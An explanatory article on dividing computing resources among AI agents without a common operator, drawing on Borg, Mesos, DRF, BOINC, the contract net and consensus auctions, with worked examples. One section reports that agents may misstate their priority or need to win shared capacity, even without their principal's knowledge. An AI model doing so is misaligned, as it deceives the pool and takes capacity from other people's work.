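# Allocating and controlling computing resources among AI agents when no single operator is in charge

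## The problem of sharing computers that no one party runs

Resource allocation is the division of limited computing capacity among the programs that need it. Scheduling is the part of allocation that determines which program runs now, on which machine, and which one waits. When one party owns the machines, it can settle these questions by writing and enforcing rules. But AI agents now also run on people's own laptops, on rented machines and through online services that belong to many companies, and no party has the power to decide whose work goes first across all of them.

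An agent here is a program built on an AI model that plans and acts over many steps for someone, using tools and computing resources. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the core of such a program as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, the model takes in the result, and the loop repeats. Nobody can say beforehand how many rounds a task will need, so it is hard to forecast how much computing an agent will use.

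An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An operator is whoever administers a machine or network and can enforce rules on it. The principal and the operator are usually the same person on a home computer, but in a company an employee usually gives the agent its task while the IT department controls the machine. A pool is whatever a set of agents shares, such as machines, bandwidth or an allowance on an online service.

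The resources in a pool behave differently. An idle hour on a processor or a GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the arithmetic for AI models) can't be recovered. A job occupies memory temporarily, and a model too large for a machine's memory usually can't run on that machine. Bandwidth is the rate at which a connection carries data. Jobs on phones and laptops also use battery charge, which the owner may want for something else.

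Service quotas limit how much a customer may use an online service in a minute or a day. They matter because many agents send their heaviest work, running the AI model, to a provider's data centre, so the quota can run out while the local machine sits nearly idle. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose agents share one daily allowance of credits for an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, the credits run out well before the daily reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little.

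Agents also tend to need several resources together. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes services that depend on other services. For example, an AI model that answers requests needs a stage that prepares the data and a machine that hosts the model, and each of these needs processing power and storage. A job that has GPU time but lacks the bandwidth to receive its data cannot use the GPU.

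### An example: ten GPU-hours and three agents

Suppose ten GPU-hours are available tonight on machines that belong to several households, and three agents have work to run on those machines. Agent A can use 7 hours, each worth 5 to its principal. Agent B can use 6 hours, worth 3 each, and agent C can use 4, worth 2 each. Together they could use 17 hours, so some work will not get done.

Someone who knew all these numbers could easily find the best division by ranking the work from most to least valuable and assigning hours in that order until they ran out. This ranking is a priority order, which decides whose work goes first when not all of it fits. A gets its 7 hours, B gets the remaining 3, and C gets nothing, for a total value of 7 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 44. Efficiency is the total value users get from an allocation compared with the best possible total, so this division is fully efficient.

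C's principal may dislike this result. Fairness is a separate standard from efficiency, and people disagree about whether it requires equal hours, hours in proportion to need, or a guaranteed minimum. The simplest version, an equal split, gives each agent 3.33 hours and lowers the total to 33.3.

Now suppose the pool ranks jobs by the value each agent declares, and C falsely declares 6 per hour. C goes to the front and takes 4 hours, A takes the remaining 6, and B gets nothing. C's hours are still worth only 2 each to its principal, so the true total is 4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 38.

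| How the pool divides the hours | A | B | C | Total value | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By true value | 7 | 3 | 0 | 44 | 100% |
| Equally | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 33.3 | 76% |
| By declared value, with C declaring 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 38 | 86% |

C's principal gains 8 from the lie, and the other two lose 14 between them. With only C lying, the ranking still produces a higher total than the equal split, but it can produce a lower one if B also overstates its value. If B and C both outrank A, B gets 6 hours, C gets 4, and the total falls to 26. The equal split stays at 33.3 whatever anyone declares, because it ignores declared values. A rule that uses declared values can therefore do much better than one that ignores them, but it can also do worse.

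The example leaves out costs, harm to others and the effect of delay. Lovén and colleagues write the total for their own setting as W = ΣV − Σcost − μ·Ext, where ΣV is the total value of the completed tasks, Σcost is what the providers spend on running them, Ext is harm to others, such as energy use or congestion, and μ is the weight given to that harm. The ten-hour pool counts only ΣV, as if the households' electricity were free. Lovén and colleagues also let a task lose value as it is delayed, down to zero once its deadline has passed, whereas in the example any hour tonight is equally good.

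Adding A's 35 to B's 9 assumes that a point of value means the same thing in both households. If points measure what people would pay, the allocation with the highest total can put a rich household's trivial job ahead of a poor household's urgent one.

### Three kinds of network

Who could impose the best division of computing resources depends on what authority the participants have in common. Hardware ownership alone doesn't determine this. Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by the least shared governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

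In a single-operator network, also called singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can set and enforce rules throughout. It can have an outside vendor run a model and still be the single operator, as long as it keeps authority over the system. Such an organisation could give A its 7 hours. If C's declaration looked odd, it could examine C's records or overrule the declaration.

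A federated network has several operators that follow agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a platform may require them as a condition of joining. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a common framework. Even two teams inside one business may form a federation if each governs its own agents and has its own interests.

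An open network has no common authority. Some participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily, but nobody can make the others join, and distrusting unknown agents by default is sensible. Participants can easily misjudge which kind of network they are in. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think of its customer-service system as entirely its own until a customer uses an agent to contact it. The system then includes an agent that the company does not govern.

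Participants can have ordinary reasons to refuse to appoint a single operator, as a scenario constructed by Lovén and colleagues illustrates. A city wants to detect traffic incidents using cameras and small computers at street level, together with a large AI model in a commercial data centre. The raw video is not allowed to leave the city's own systems, the cloud provider sets its own terms, and neither side will hand over control of its capacity. There is also no time to negotiate each case, because an alert that arrives after the vehicle has passed is useless.

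The household pool fits the open kind if its members have made no agreements. Reid and colleagues wrote their Australian study for organisations and did not directly analyse dealings between one consumer's agent and another's. Their categories apply fairly easily to neighbours sharing computers, but it is less clear that their recommended controls do.

### Personal agents as an existing case

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own Mac, Windows or Linux machine. It manages mail and calendars, browses the web, runs commands and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. The user chooses an AI model hosted by a provider or one that runs on the same computer. *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (Hale, 2026) covers phone apps for controlling the agents remotely.

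The project describes its software as "designed for a single operator", meaning one operator per installation. Each owner controls one or a few machines, and nobody controls the whole collection. A non-profit foundation maintains the code and signs each release. By default, an installation contacts the foundation only for a daily check for new versions, which the owner can turn off. The foundation therefore cannot see how busy the machines are or what they are doing. Since the licence lets anyone change the code, an owner could also remove any limit that the foundation built in.

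The project's site, summarising a magazine profile, gives a figure of half a million systems. The blogger thezvi writes in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw* that scheduled tasks check in every 30 minutes by default. If the site's figure is right and every owner kept that default on a machine that was always on, the systems would check in 24 million times a day. Many of them would then call the same commercial models, using their owners' individual access keys. Nobody planned that load, and each provider can limit only the requests that reach its own service.

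Such agents also appear on networks that nominally have a single operator. Sims, in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, reports that the security company Token found OpenClaw in use at a fifth of its clients, possibly without the approval of their IT departments.

Networks of agents without a common authority exist, but the agents in them don't necessarily share machines. An OpenClaw agent mostly works on its owner's computer and shares model providers, websites and network links with other people's agents. The team features described on the project's site and the collaboration changes listed in InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) are a step towards shared use, but among people who already know each other. The pool of ten GPU-hours requires strangers to run work on one another's hardware. Networks that rent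 out phones and gaming PCs are better precedents for that.

### What goes missing with the operator

Without an operator, nobody reliably knows what the agents need. A company doesn't know this perfectly either, but it can measure past use and question an employee who marks everything as urgent. In the household pool, only B's principal knows that B's hours are worth 3. Reid and colleagues list misreporting priority or need among the ways an agent may compete for a shared resource, and they note that this behaviour can arise while the agent runs, without its principal asking for it or knowing about it. C's false 6 could therefore come from an agent told to get the job done tonight, even if the neighbour it works for is honest.

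Even the equal split, which ignores declared values, relies on an honest count of participants. Reid and colleagues report more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. The ratio doesn't prove deception, since one person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a rule that gave each agent an equal share would give people with many agents far more than people with few.

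Nobody can enforce decisions across all the machines, either. Each household can remove any job from its own machine, but it cannot make the household next door accept a job, or stop one there to make room for something more valuable (computer scientists call this preemption). Punishment is also weak. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent as they might an employee. Where nobody issues identities, an agent that broke a promise can return under a new name. Even when a software fix is in everyone's interest, each owner has to install it. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* mentions a critical flaw, since patched by the project, that researchers had found in over 17,500 installations exposed to the internet.

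Without a single operator, it is also harder to trust the machines. An operator can trust its own computers because it bought them, chose their software and has no motive to cheat itself. When A's work goes to a stranger's gaming PC, that stranger may be able to read the data, return an invented answer, or bill for 7 hours after running 5. Running the job again elsewhere would expose many false answers, but it would use scarce hours twice. It would not stop a stranger from returning the correct answer and keeping a copy of the data. In the traffic example, the city avoids this risk by not letting raw video leave its systems, which also rules out every outside machine for that part of the work.

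The set of machines is also unstable. Data-centre computers fail occasionally, but a household computer also leaves the pool when somebody closes the lid, starts a game or wants to save battery. Suppose that one household was due to supply 3 of A's 7 hours but switches its machine off before the work starts. Seven hours remain, 4 with A and 3 with B, and they produce 4 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 29. An operator would move B's 3 hours to A and get 35. In the household pool, B's principal would have to give up those hours and has no reason to do so.

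## How a cluster manager allocates when one operator is in charge

A company that owns all its machines avoids most of these problems, and its methods show what the other kinds of network have to replace. It uses a cluster manager, software that determines which jobs run on which machines, and when. Google's is called Borg. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how it runs hundreds of thousands of jobs for Google's own developers in groups of machines called cells, which have a median size of about 10,000 machines.

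### One job's path through Borg

Suppose an analyst's agent has to sort a year of customer complaints on a system that works like Borg. It splits the job into 20 tasks, each a copy of the same program handling some of the complaints, and requests 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory per task. The request also includes an owner and a priority, and can restrict the job to certain kinds of machine.

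Borg first checks the owner's quota, which is the most that a user's jobs may request at one time at a given priority. Users buy quota in advance, typically for months. Suppose the analyst's team has a quota of 200 GB of memory at batch priority, and its other jobs already request 60 GB. The agent's job has 20 tasks that need 160 GB, which would bring the total to 220 GB, so Borg rejects it immediately. The agent resubmits the job with 15 tasks, which brings the total to 180 GB, and Borg admits it.

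Admission doesn't guarantee that a job will run. Google sells no more production-priority quota than a cell can supply, so users can normally expect a production job within their quota to run. Google deliberately oversells quota at lower priorities. Every user has unlimited quota at priority zero, but a job there may stay in the queue because the cell lacks room.

The scheduler reads the queue from the highest priority down, taking turns between users within each priority so that a single huge job doesn't hold up everyone behind it. For each task, it looks for machines with enough room, counting space used by lower-priority tasks as available because it could evict them. It then scores those machines, favoring ones where it would evict few tasks, where the program's files are already present, and where the placement would strand few resources. Ten idle cores are stranded, for example, when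 other tasks have taken all of the machine's memory. Verma and colleagues found that this scoring packs work 3–5% more efficiently than filling each machine as tightly as possible.

The scheduler examines machines in random order until it has enough candidates, rather than searching the whole cell for the best placement. It also reuses old scores and treats identical tasks as one case. Placing a cell's entire workload from scratch took a few hundred seconds with these shortcuts, but had not finished after three days without them.

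A task typically starts about 25 seconds after submission, and installing its files takes most of that time. On each machine, a local program called the Borglet starts the task inside a container, which lets the operating system cap how much of the machine the task uses. Processor time is a rate, so the Borglet can slow down a task that reaches its cap and let it continue. Memory is not a rate, so Borg normally kills a task that tries to use more memory than it requested.

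If the scheduler picks the same machine for a production task and finds too little room, it kills lower-priority tasks, starting with the lowest, until the new one fits. A task can request a warning to give it time to save its work, and the warning arrives in about 80% of cases. Production tasks may not preempt one another, because one eviction could then set off a chain in which each displaced task pushed out another of slightly lower priority.

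The evicted task returns to the queue and starts again, perhaps on another machine. The same happens to a machine's tasks when the machine stops responding to the central controller. If the machine comes back, the controller has its Borglet kill the tasks that now run elsewhere, to avoid duplicate work. Google expects programs to tolerate these restarts, for instance by saving their progress in shared storage. Sorting complaints is easy to resume, but an agent interrupted while sending replies to customers may send the same replies again unless it kept a record of them outside the machine.

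### Priority bands and overcommitment

Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Borg*, analysed records of eight cells from May 2019 and compared them with records of one cell from May 2011. By 2019 Google had spread its priorities over a range from 0 to 450, in five bands:

| Band | Priority numbers | Internal charge | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | up to 99 | none | no promised level of service |
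| Best-effort batch | 110–115 | low | no promised level; a separate queue releases jobs when the cell can take them |
| Mid | 116–119 | below production | weaker promises than production |
| Production | 120–359 | full price | Borg evicts lower bands to keep its promises |
| Monitoring | 360 and above | not given | jobs critical to the infrastructure, including those that watch other jobs |

The charges discourage users from marking everything as production, but they don't stop users from requesting more than they need. Users have good reason to, since a service must handle its busiest hour and a task that runs out of memory fails. In the 2019 records, production jobs used about 30% of the processor capacity set aside for them and about 65% of the memory.

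Borg lets batch work use resources that other tasks have requested but aren't using. A new task's reservation starts at the full amount it requested. After 300 seconds, Borg slowly lowers it towards the task's actual use plus a safety margin, and raises it quickly if use rises. If one of the complaint-sorting tasks requested 8 GB and uses 3 GB, its reservation might settle at 4 GB, leaving the other 4 GB for batch work. Production tasks never depend on these reclaimed resources. If tasks use more than predicted and a machine runs short, Borg slows or kills the lower-priority tasks.

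This is called overcommitment, and by 2019 Google relied on it heavily. The limits users requested added up to well over 100% of the cells' capacity, for both memory and processors. In one cell, the limits for best-effort batch jobs alone added up to about 140% of the memory.

Verma and colleagues measured what such policies save by taking snapshots of 15 real cells and removing machines in a simulator until the workload no longer fitted. About 20% of the work in the median cell ran in reclaimed resources. Moving production and other work into separate cells would have required 20–30% more machines in the median cell, and rounding every production request up to a standard size would have required 30–50% more resources. The team also tried a smaller safety margin on a live cell for a week, then an intermediate one the next week. Tasks ran out of memory slightly more often, but Google judged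 this trade-off worthwhile and adopted the intermediate setting in other cells. Bashir, Deng and colleagues later tested policies that predict the peak use of a whole machine in *Take it to the Limit* (2021). These policies raised usable processor capacity on Google's production machines by 10–16% compared with no overcommitment.

The evidence on actual utilisation is mixed. Tirmazi and colleagues found that the median machine's processor use was 20–40% higher in 2019 than in 2011, and its memory use 3–30% higher. But they also concluded that the fraction of capacity used, averaged hourly over whole cells, had not risen significantly. Their firmer result is that users could place more work on the same machines, so Google had to buy fewer new ones.

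In the same study, the largest 1% of jobs consumed over 99% of the resources. A small job queued behind one of these can wait far longer than it takes to run, so the scheduler has to protect small jobs from large ones. AI agents may not follow the same distribution, but an agent that may loop five times or five thousand could easily produce a similar one. Borg automatically kills a job when its registered parent ends, which suits agents that start further jobs.

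### Where the decision is taken

In Borg, users state what they need and a central scheduler picks the machines. *Mesos*, by Hindman, Konwinski and colleagues, describes a cluster manager of the same name from the University of California, Berkeley, designed for organisations that run several frameworks. Each framework manages its own kind of job and has its own scheduler. Mesos offers a framework free resources, and the framework, rather than a central scheduler, chooses what to run on them or turns the offer down.

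In the Mesos paper's example, a machine reports 4 free processors and 4 GB of free memory. The master, the central part of Mesos, offers all of it to framework 1. The framework replies with two tasks, one needing 2 processors and 1 GB, the other 1 processor and 2 GB. The master can then offer the remaining processor and 1 GB to framework 2. An open offer counts against a framework's share, which gives the framework a reason to answer quickly. The master also withdraws offers that go unanswered for too long.

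The master doesn't need a full description of every job, because frameworks know their own work best. But nobody computes a joint plan, and a framework with unusual needs may wait a long time for a suitable offer. The scheme works best with short tasks, which keep freeing up room. In the Facebook workload that Hindman and colleagues used as a model, the median task lasted 23 seconds. An agent that holds a machine for six hours is a poor fit. The master can kill such tasks after a grace period, so frameworks control only how they use their share.

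Omega, another Google design, uses optimistic concurrency control to let several schedulers work on the whole cell at once (Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues, *Omega*, 2013). Each scheduler works from a copy of the cell's state, plans its placements, and tries to write them into the shared record. If two schedulers have claimed the same memory, one claim fails and that scheduler tries again. In a poster, Schwarzkopf and colleagues report that 32 schedulers remained workable at ten times the workload of the time. Borg has since adopted the idea of separate schedulers for different kinds of work.

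Kubernetes is open-source software from Google, and many of Borg's engineers worked on it. Its central server only processes requests and updates the record of what should be running. Separate programs read that record and act on it. One replaces failed copies of a program, and another manages the machines. An organisation can therefore swap in a different scheduler without rebuilding the rest. It can also run the system on its own hardware or on rented machines.

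None of these designs is decentralised in the sense that matters for the household pool. Mesos and Omega divide scheduling decisions among several schedulers, but every scheduler depends on one record of resource allocations, and the organisation that runs the cluster sets the rules.

### Sharing several resources fairly

Priorities don't determine how users of equal rank should divide a cluster. With a single resource, the usual rule is max-min fairness, which gives everyone an equal share and passes whatever a user doesn't want to the others. With several resources, it is unclear what to equalise. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule for this case in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* in 2011, and one of the Mesos allocation policies implements it.

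For example, two users might share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user 2's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need the largest fraction of. Each of user 1's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is processors. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) gives both users the same share of their dominant resources and makes that share as large as possible.

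If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, the conditions are:

- equal dominant shares: 2y/9 = z/3
- processors: y + 3z ≤ 9
- memory: 4y + z ≤ 18

The largest solution is y = 3 and z = 2. User 1 gets 3 processors and 12 GB of memory, and user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 GB. Each has two thirds of its dominant resource. All the processors are busy, so neither user can use the remaining 4 GB of memory.

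*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives a formula for the common dominant share. Let d(i,r) be the fraction of resource r that a task of user i needs, divided by the fraction it needs of its dominant resource. The common dominant share is 1 divided by the largest total for any resource, where a resource's total is the sum of d(i,r) over all users. In the example, the total is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 for processors and 1 + 1/6 = 7/6 for memory, so the share is 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. A running scheduler doesn't need the formula. Whenever there is room, it starts a task for the user whose dominant share is currently smallest.

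DRF is truthful, meaning that a user can't run more tasks by misstating what its tasks need. Suppose user 1 claims 2 processors per task when it needs only 1. The common share falls to one half, and user 1 receives 4.5 processors and 9 GB, which is enough memory for only 2.25 tasks, compared with 3 when it reported its needs accurately.

The general argument has two cases. Call the common share under honest requests x.

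- If a lie leaves the common share at x or lower, the liar gets no more than x of the resource it truly needs most, so it can't run more tasks.
- If a lie raises the common share above x, every other user receives at least as much of every resource as before. Some resource had already run out under honest requests. The others now take at least as much of it, so no more than before is left for the liar, and again it can't run more tasks.

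Other plausible rules lack this property. One gives each user an equal share of every resource and lets users trade at market prices. In the example, this leaves user 2 with 55% of the processors. If user 2 falsely claims to need 2 GB per task, its share rises to 60% and it can run 1.8 tasks instead of about 1.64, whereas the same lie would gain it nothing under DRF.

The proof assumes that each user needs its resources in fixed proportions, which isn't true of some real workloads. For example, a program that can either keep earlier results in memory or recompute them can trade memory for processor time. The two-case argument above also assumes that every user needs some of every resource. Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to users who don't need every resource, and show that it withstands groups of users who coordinate their lies.

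Tasks must also be divisible, which is harder to arrange because half the memory that a model needs is usually useless. The documentation of Volcano, a scheduler for Kubernetes that offers DRF, has an example with 100 processors and 400 GB of memory. Each task of job A needs 2 processors and 8 GB, and each task of job B needs 1 processor and 32 GB. DRF would give A 25 tasks and B 6.25. A real cluster can start only 6 of B's tasks, and the 8 GB left over goes to a 26th task for A. Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can be truthful, guarantee each user at least what an equal split would give, and leave no way to help one user without hurting another. They designed a rule for indivisible tasks that gives up truthfulness.

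This kind of fairness can greatly reduce total value. With m resources, DRF may achieve only about 1/m of the highest possible total. Parkes and colleagues show that, in their setting, the same is true of every truthful rule and every rule that guarantees the value of an equal split. Google's Borg takes a different approach by using quotas. Verma and colleagues say these reduce the need for DRF because the hard bargaining over shares happens when users buy quota.

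### Scheduling what agents ask of a shared model

An organisation that hosts its own AI model must also manage a queue of requests to that model, and counts of processors and gigabytes describe these requests badly. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates its answer one token at a time and keeps intermediate results in memory as it goes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models*, observe that requests come in bursts and vary greatly in length, and that agents add to both problems. They judge that most existing systems are adapted from general cloud software not designed for this work, and that keeping service fair among many customers remains an open problem.

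If agents take turns by request, an agent whose requests run to 20,000 tokens gets 40 times as many tokens as one whose requests run to 500. Fair queueing by tokens corrects this by keeping a running count of each agent's tokens and taking the next request from the agent with the lowest count. After one long request from the first agent, the server can process 40 short ones from the second before their counts are level. If the second agent has no requests waiting, the server continues with the first, so no capacity is wasted.

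Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so the server has to update each user's count as the model generates the answer. A user who returns after a quiet week would have a very low count and could monopolise the server until that count caught up with the others. The scheduler can prevent this by raising a returning user's count to the lowest count among the users already waiting.

Even a fair queue of single calls can be slow for agents, because an agent's principal gets nothing useful until the last call is done. Suppose two agents each need four one-minute calls, one after another, on a server that handles one call at a time. If the server alternates between the agents, they finish after 7 and 8 minutes. If it treats each agent's run as a single program and completes one before starting the other, they finish after 4 and 8 minutes. The average wait drops from 7.5 minutes to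 6, and neither agent finishes later.

The gain depends on what happens between calls. If both agents spend a minute using a tool after each call, the server has to fill those gaps anyway, and the two methods produce the same timetable. Scheduling by program also works better when it is known in advance which programs are short, which is usually not the case with agents. The server can instead favour programs that have used few resources so far, which helps most when a few programs use nearly all the resources, as Google's largest jobs did.

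A scheduler that hands out GPUs one at a time can also block models that need several. Suppose a cluster has 6 GPUs and two agents each want to start a model that needs 4. The scheduler may give each agent 3, and then neither model can start. Gang scheduling avoids this by allocating nothing to a job until everything the job needs to start is available. Volcano's sample configuration places gang scheduling alongside priority and ahead of DRF. Its documentation recommends DRF for clusters that mix processor-heavy, memory-heavy and GPU-heavy jobs.

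Google's savings from overcommitment may not carry over to these workloads. An agent that waits for a remote model leaves its own processor mostly idle, so it is a good candidate for sharing a machine. The model server is a worse candidate because it has to keep the model in GPU memory even when no requests arrive, which leaves much less spare capacity for other jobs.

### What central control offers, and what it needs

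The strongest argument for a single operator is that it can see every job and machine. Google's Borg can give a batch job the memory that a mail service isn't using because one controller tracks both. Verma and colleagues simulated moving every user with more than 100 TiB of memory in use to a private cell, and found that Google would have needed 2 to 16 times as many cells and 20–150% more machines. This is about the nearest thing to a measurement of how many extra machines are needed when they are kept apart, though it comes from one company's workload.

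Central control is also quick. A normal pass over Borg's queue takes less than half a second, and the scheduler can make room for an urgent job by killing a less important one, without anyone having to negotiate with that job's owner. Central control also makes responsibility clear. Borg records every job submission and task event along with the owner, so an engineer who finds a runaway job knows whose it is and can stop it.

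Google limits how far it centralises by keeping cells independent of one another, so that an operator's mistake or a spreading failure stays within one cell. Verma and colleagues give this, more than any technical limit, as the main reason not to build larger cells.

The benefits depend on Google's powers over its own machines and staff, including the power to keep a single register of users. In Borg, a user is a developer or team inside Google, and quotas, turns and charges are all tied to that user's name. Machines with different owners have no such register unless the owners agree on one. DRF's truthfulness doesn't stop a user from registering twice, because it covers only what users say about their tasks and takes the number of users as given. In the nine-processor example, user 1 could register under two names and run about 4.2 tasks instead of the 3 it should get.

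The operator can also check what users claim, and needs to, because people game schedulers inside companies too. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so users ran pointless loops to raise their measured utilization. Early Borg users requested more than they needed so that fewer of other users' tasks would share their machines. Google responded by improving the isolation between tasks, and later added software that adjusts a job's limits to its observed use.

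These remedies depend on trustworthy measurements, which a stranger's gaming PC may not supply. A pool of such machines can't safely reassign memory that a task appears not to be using. It has to reserve the full amount requested or accept that some jobs will fail, and either choice loses part of the benefit of sharing.

Google's administrators can delete any job in a cell. Users tolerate this because they work for the same company and Borg usually reschedules an evicted job elsewhere. In the household pool, people can delete jobs only on their own machines.

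If a machine loses contact with Borg's central controller, its tasks keep running so that a controller failure doesn't take down every service. Google can accept this because the Borglet, Borg's agent on each machine, will follow the controller's instructions once the connection returns. On somebody else's computer, a job that has lost contact stops only if the software there still follows the controller's instructions or the owner ends it.

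## Placing agents' work on personal devices

A network of home computers has no central scheduler like Google's Borg to assign jobs to machines. Either the machines request work, or whoever has work must find a machine whose owner will accept it. In both cases the owner can take the machine back at any moment, so the network must be designed to handle jobs that stop halfway.

### BOINC: devices that request work

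BOINC is open-source software for volunteer computing, in which people let scientific projects run jobs on their own computers and phones. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes how it works. Each project runs a server that holds a queue of jobs. The owner of a device installs a client program, chooses which projects to support, and sets the conditions for running their jobs.

The BOINC client lets a computer's owner forbid work at certain hours or while the computer is in use, and cap memory, disk space and network traffic. It can also repeatedly pause and resume a job to limit heat. On phones, the client runs jobs only when the phone is plugged in and fully charged, and it connects only over WiFi. The client opens every connection itself, so it works behind home firewalls that block incoming traffic.

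The client keeps its supply of work between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the limits are 4 and 12 hours, and a machine has two processors with 3 and 6 hours of work left. The first has fallen below 4 hours, so the client requests 9 + 6 = 15 hours of work to bring both up to 12. The request also describes the hardware, how much of the time it is available, and how much work is already waiting.

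The project's server then chooses the jobs. It skips any that the device would probably finish too late. For example, a job that needs to run for 5 hours will take about 10 hours on a PC that is available half the time. If 8 hours of other work is waiting, the job should finish in about 18 hours. The server can send it if the deadline is 24 hours away, but not if it is 12.

Once jobs are on the device, the client decides which one runs. It normally rotates between projects every hour, and it regularly simulates this rotation to check whether any job would miss its deadline. Suppose one job needs 3 more hours of computing and is due in 4 hours, while another needs 4 more hours and is due in 10. If they alternate, the first job finishes after 5 hours at the earliest, which is too late. The client therefore runs the first job straight through, so it finishes after 3 hours and the second after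 7, both on time.

Every few minutes, the client signals the running job to save a checkpoint, a record of its progress from which it can resume. If the owner starts using the device again, the client suspends the job and resumes it later. The checkpoint normally stays on that device, so if the device never reconnects, the work is lost except for any finished output files the job had already uploaded.

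The server can't detect this until the deadline passes without a result. It then creates a new copy of the job and gives it to another device that requests work. A short deadline reveals lost jobs sooner, but it rules out slow devices and those that are rarely on. Anderson suggests a deadline of a few weeks for projects where only total output matters. An agent that needs one result before it can plan its next step can't wait that long. It could send the same job to two devices and use the first answer. If each device had an independent 80% chance of finishing in time, this would raise the chance of getting an answer in time to 96%, but it could use up to twice as much computing.

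BOINC can also divide a project's capacity among several people who submit jobs. Each person has a balance that grows at a set rate up to a maximum and falls as their jobs run. The person with the highest balance goes first, so someone with an occasional small batch gets ahead of someone who always has jobs waiting. Agents that work in bursts would do well under this rule. But the project has to run the server and set the rates, so it is the single operator of the queue even though it has no authority over the machines. The three households with agents A, B and C could set up such a server, but they would first have to agree on who would run it.

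One of BOINC's protections for device owners is weaker when AI work runs on the GPU. BOINC runs ordinary jobs at the lowest priority the operating system offers, so the owner's programs barely slow down, but it runs GPU jobs at normal priority because they perform badly at low priority. An owner who wants to play a game may therefore have to suspend an AI job, and the job must also free its GPU memory if the game needs it.

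### The contract net: announcing a task and collecting bids

The machine that has the work can also start the search. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed a standard set of messages for doing so. The machine with a task is its manager, and the machine that carries it out is the contractor. Any machine can take either role, and can manage one task while working on another.

Suppose agent A's computer has three hours of audio to transcribe. It broadcasts an announcement with four parts:

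- a short description of the task
- the requirements, such as a GPU with 12 GB of free memory
- the facts that a bid must contain, such as the expected finishing time
- the closing time for bids

Idle machines that meet the requirements compare the open announcements, and each bids on the task that suits it best. The manager compares the bids and sends the winner, called the contractor, an award and the data it needs to start. The manager can make the award as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. Managers and contractors thus choose each other without a central server. The contractor reports back when it finishes, and sometimes along the way. It can also split the task and announce the pieces, becoming the manager for those.

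If no bids arrive, the manager can repeat the announcement and request an immediate reply from every machine. If machines are busy, the manager waits because they may be free later. If none qualifies, it can relax the requirements. When nearly every machine is busy, announcements mostly add traffic, so Smith has idle machines announce themselves instead. A manager with a suitable task then sends it directly to the idle machine. This resembles BOINC's requests for work, but without a project server.

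When a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again, because the manager has a record of which machine had it. But over home internet connections, the manager can't easily tell a failed contractor from a disconnected one. A contractor that has stopped responding may still be working, and if the manager reassigns its task, two machines will do the same job. Losing the manager is worse for the contractor, which may spend hours on a result that nobody collects if the manager's laptop is closed for good.

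Smith tested the protocol in a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic, where every machine served the same purpose. Bids under the protocol are binding, but nobody can enforce them when the machines belong to strangers. An owner's software could bid on five tasks and carry out only the most profitable one. Later extensions set a fee in advance for backing out, which helps only if somebody can collect it.

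### Consensus auctions between neighbouring machines

In a contract net, each manager chooses a contractor for its own task, so several managers may pick the same machine, and their tasks then queue there. A consensus-based auction avoids this by having the machines agree on assignments for the whole set of tasks. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes two versions for fleets of autonomous vehicles, one that gives each vehicle a single task and one that lets a vehicle take a bundle of tasks.

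In an example of the single-task version, three home computers each score how well they could do each of two tasks, based on factors such as their speed and their owners' settings.

| Computer | Sorting photos | Transcribing audio |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 |
| Q | 8 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 6 |

Each computer first bids on the task it scores highest on. P bids 9 on the photos, Q bids 8 on the photos, and R bids 6 on the audio. Each computer then sends its neighbours a list of the highest known bid for each task, which computer made it, and how recent the information is. Newer information replaces older information, and a higher bid replaces a lower one. P has outbid Q on the photos, and Q's score of 3 on the audio can't beat R's 6. The lists now match, so the auction ends with P sorting photos and R transcribing audio.

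The total score is 9 + 6 = 15. The best possible total is 16, with Q on the photos and P on the audio. Consensus auctions can miss the best allocation because each computer bids to maximize its own score, but under certain conditions they always reach at least half of the best total. One condition is that winning one task must not make another more valuable to the same computer. Agents' tasks often violate this condition. For example, a computer that has downloaded a large video for one step can do the next step without another transfer, so the next step is worth more to it than to the other computers.

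The computers don't all need to be in direct contact, because the lists spread from neighbour to neighbour. But if P wins the photos and then shuts down, its bid of 9 stays on everyone's list, so Q doesn't take the task. The auction only decides who takes each task, so another mechanism, such as an expiry time on each win, has to detect that P is gone and reopen the bidding.

### Simulated tests of decentralised placement

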